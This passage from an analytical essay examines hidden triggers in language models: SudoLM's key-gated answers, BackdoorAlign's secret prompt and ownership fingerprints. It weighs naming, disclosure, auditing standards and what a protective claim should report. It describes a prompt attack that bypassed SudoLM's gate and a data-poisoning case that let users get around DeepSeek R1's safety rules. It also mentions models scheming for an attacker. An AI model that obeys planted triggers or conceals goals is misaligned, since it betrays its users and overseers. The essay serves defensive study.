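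The chipmaker NVIDIA is stricter about hardware. In August 2025 it responded to proposals for chips that someone could disable remotely without the user's knowledge. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that no secret backdoor can be "good", because each one is a vulnerability that others may exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 and which encrypted data but gave the government access through a store of keys. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and the government's access damaged users' trust.

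NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the chips that these proposals would affect. The point about a single weak spot still applies to SudoLM, where one leaked key unlocks the restricted answers for anyone. It applies much less to a fingerprint, because a stranger who learns the secret input can make the model say "hedgehog" or remove the fingerprint with further training, but gains no control over the model's users.

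NVIDIA accepts features such as remote wiping of a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them. By that test, a trigger that the user knows about and can turn off is far easier to defend than one that only the model's owner knows about.

### Should ordinary controls do the work, and are benchmarks enough?

Another opposing view is that owners should use ordinary security controls instead of hidden triggers. Li and Kim accept that some owners will choose triggers anyway, but want those owners to provide evidence that matches their claims.

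This explains why triggers need testing, but most of the objection still holds. An owner may prefer something cheap without that being a wise choice, and a weak layer can do harm if it becomes an excuse to leave out a stronger one. The argument from cost also fails for SudoLM, since Li and Kim themselves rate its costs as high. The reply is more convincing for fingerprints, which can still help once someone else has the model.

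Li and Kim argue that good benchmark results are not enough, because a protective trigger can look effective in a narrow test and then fail when the questions change, someone fine-tunes the model or an attacker looks for a way around it. They also consider the opposing view, that such results are enough because machine-learning researchers work quickly and can rarely test everything.

A claim that a hidden trigger provides security has to be tested against people trying to defeat it. SudoLM's medical gate withheld nearly everything when users asked directly, but leaked almost half of its restricted answers under a prompt attack. A benchmark score for a friendly writing style can be useful without such tests, because nobody is trying to defeat the style.

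The same reply applies to Li and Kim's own tests. In their abstract, they call for evaluation that makes these claims "provable", but in their conclusion they ask for "falsifiable" claims. Only the second goal is realistic, because a test can show that a trigger fails, but passing every listed test can't prove that no other attack would work.

### Is "Secret Alignment" a better name?

Li and Kim chose the word "alignment" for Secret Alignment because their mechanism, like other alignment methods, steers a model's outputs towards what people intend. General alignment affects answers to a wide range of inputs, and safety alignment suppresses harmful answers. Secret Alignment affects only a hidden part of the model's behaviour.

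However, the word "alignment" has several competing meanings. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) treats alignment as a relation, so anyone who uses the term has to say what is aligned and with what. The next table lists the three meanings the paper discusses, and its last column applies each one to a malicious backdoor that works as its attacker planned.

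| Meaning | What should be aligned | With what | Is the malicious backdoor aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on a task | The developer's intentions | Yes, if the attacker counts as the developer |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people really use them | An outside standard of what is good for society | No |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of very advanced future AI | Goals that don't involve taking control from humans | The question hardly applies |

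Li and Kim's use of "alignment" is closest to task reliability. They call the mechanism "value-neutral" and say it can also create openings for attack, which suggests the name covers malicious backdoors too. But they define Secret Alignment as a hidden link "intended to enforce a policy", and their examples are all protective. If the name covers only protective uses, it refers to the same thing as "positive backdoor", and "alignment" expresses the approval that "positive" did.

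Many readers will take the word "alignment" as a sign of approval. Jha and colleagues quote an influential OpenAI paper that describes models as "not aligned with their users" when they are untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. They also note that the EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the term's meanings. A regulator who reads that a model has Secret Alignment could reasonably take this as good news. But a method called alignment can still serve a bad purpose. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building A Censor's Toolkit*, argue that people already use alignment methods for censorship and manipulation.

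"Secret" can mislead readers in the opposite direction. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "secret loyalties" for models that would scheme on an attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. "Deceptive alignment" is an established term for an AI that hides its long-term goals from people. "Secret Alignment" sounds like both terms, although a fingerprint involves neither scheming nor hidden goals.

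The term "positive backdoor" also doesn't indicate who knows about the trigger. Authorised users know SudoLM's key, while customers protected by BackdoorAlign aren't supposed to see its prompt. Someone who downloads a fingerprinted model may not know that it contains a fingerprint. The term covers both keeping a password secret, which is normal, and concealing that a password exists, which needs more justification.

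Jha and colleagues recommend qualified terms that make clear what a researcher is studying. For hidden triggers, a plain description would do this better than either label. It would be longer than "Secret Alignment", but readers could check every part of it. Li and Kim already use such a description, "trigger-activated hidden behaviors". Writers could add who installed the trigger, what it is for and who knows about it, as in "an undisclosed ownership trigger installed by the publisher".

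### Transparent to whom?

Li and colleagues say that beneficial triggers are typically "transparent" and that people should be able to audit them. Later in the paper, they say that the model's owner controls the triggers, which are "invisible to end users". They also list stealthiness among the strengths of their method.

These statements are consistent only if "transparent" means that anyone who sees the trigger can understand it. A label such as B4G_ACCESS_MODE is clearer than ten random tokens, but users never see it, and the paper provides no way for an outsider to audit a model. Li and colleagues leave auditing to future tools that would find the triggers in a model, compare them with the owner's declared policies and detect unauthorised ones.

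Ordinary software security offers a more useful test. *CWE-912*, an entry in MITRE's public list of software and hardware weaknesses, classes a function as hidden if it is undocumented, missing from the specification and not available through an interface that users or administrators would notice. Such a function can make a product easier to attack even if nobody meant harm.

In MITRE's example, a manufacturer builds undocumented access into a device so its engineers can investigate failures. Attackers copy the code, find the feature and use it to read and change the device's memory. MITRE advises manufacturers to remove hidden features that attackers can reach, protect any remaining private access with cryptography and document every interface.

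The definition applies well to language models, though MITRE didn't write this entry with them in mind. An unannounced fingerprint meets all three conditions. If the publisher documents that the model has a fingerprint, the fingerprint no longer meets all three, and the publisher can do this while keeping the secret inputs private.

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. An owner's trigger is authorised, but it could still violate integrity under this definition if it is secret and does harm. They recommend keeping records of what data went into a model and where it came from. Such records would also help distinguish a declared trigger from an intruder's.

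The principles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard adopted in December 2025, also call for documenting data, models and prompts, carrying out suitable tests and communicating with end-users. ETSI defines a system prompt as a predefined input that guides a model's behaviour, and BackdoorAlign's secret prompt fits this definition. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary of the standard, developers should keep audit trails for prompts and tell end-users about a system's limitations and failure modes.

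None of the standard's thirteen principles is specifically about hidden triggers. The most natural reading is that a provider should record a secret prompt where an auditor can find it and tell users about any limits it causes, but need not publish the prompt itself. The standard isn't designed for academics who build systems only for research, so little of it applies to the people who have proposed most of these triggers so far.

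### What different people need to know

Full disclosure to everyone would defeat some triggers, but an auditor, a customer and a developer need different things.

| Who | What they need to know | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor who checks the model | Every trigger the owner installed, its purpose, its training examples and how to activate it | Nothing, although the auditor may have to keep it confidential |
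| A customer of a fine-tuning service | That the provider adds safety examples and a hidden prompt, and how they affect the customer's task | The exact prompt |
| A developer who builds on a released model | That the model has a trigger, what it is for, how often it may misfire and whether further training could weaken it | A fingerprint's secret inputs and fixed reply |

An auditor without the trigger can examine only part of what the model does. A password-locked model, for example, would seem less capable in a safety test than it really is. The auditor also needs the list of declared triggers to recognise undeclared ones. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case of an undeclared trigger, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety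 rules. A complete list of the owner's triggers would not rule out such an addition, but the auditor could use it to identify which findings need an explanation.

A provider that uses BackdoorAlign would lose little by telling customers about it. The method is already public, and a customer who plants a rival trigger doesn't need to know the provider's secret prompt. Customers can fairly expect to be told, because the provider changes their training data, lengthens every prompt, and may make their model perform slightly worse.

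Fingerprints are the harder case because a developer who doesn't know about one may erase it by accident, but announcing it could prompt thieves to look for it. A publisher could reduce this risk by stating that all its models carry fingerprints, without saying which method it used or how many secrets it planted. Thieves who follow the research would suspect a fingerprint anyway.

If a model refuses a question because the user lacks a key, the refusal should include a notice that access is restricted. Otherwise the user may conclude that the model can't answer, or that nobody is allowed to have the answer, and won't think to ask for access.

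### What a protective claim should report

Li and Kim ask researchers to state their threat model, report all six properties under realistic and hostile conditions, and explain how each failure would affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The problems with the individual methods suggest a more specific list:

1. **The adversary.** Say what the attacker can see and change, and assume that the attacker knows how the method works.
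2. **The pass mark.** Choose it before testing, for example a leak rate below 1%.
3. **Results with and without the trigger.** Give the number of trials as well as the percentage. For an access gate, report leaks and wrongful refusals separately, because overall accuracy can hide both.
4. **Deliberate attacks.** Include near-miss triggers, prompts that bypass the trigger and, if customers can fine-tune the model, hostile training data. State how much time and how many queries the attackers had.
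5. **Later training.** Test the updates that the owner expects to make, and say whether they repeat the triggered examples.
6. **Side effects.** Compare the model with one that had the same training apart from the trigger.
7. **The simplest alternative.** Show what the trigger adds to an account check, a plain instruction or a larger set of safety examples.
8. **Disclosure and recovery.** Say who knows about the trigger, how to remove it and what the owner will do if it leaks.

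The number of trials matters most when a test finds no failures. If a gate leaks nothing in n independent trials, the highest leak rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 100 trials produce no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. An owner who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a leak. These bounds apply only to the kind of question tested, not to new kinds of prompts that an attacker might invent.

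A trigger can still be useful after a poor result on one item, but the owner should narrow the claim to match. For SudoLM's medical gate, the evidence supports the claim that the model refuses nearly all direct questions that resemble its training data, as long as nobody fine-tunes it again. A hospital could use that claim to decide whether the protection is enough, which it could not do if told only that the model has a positive backdoor or Secret Alignment.
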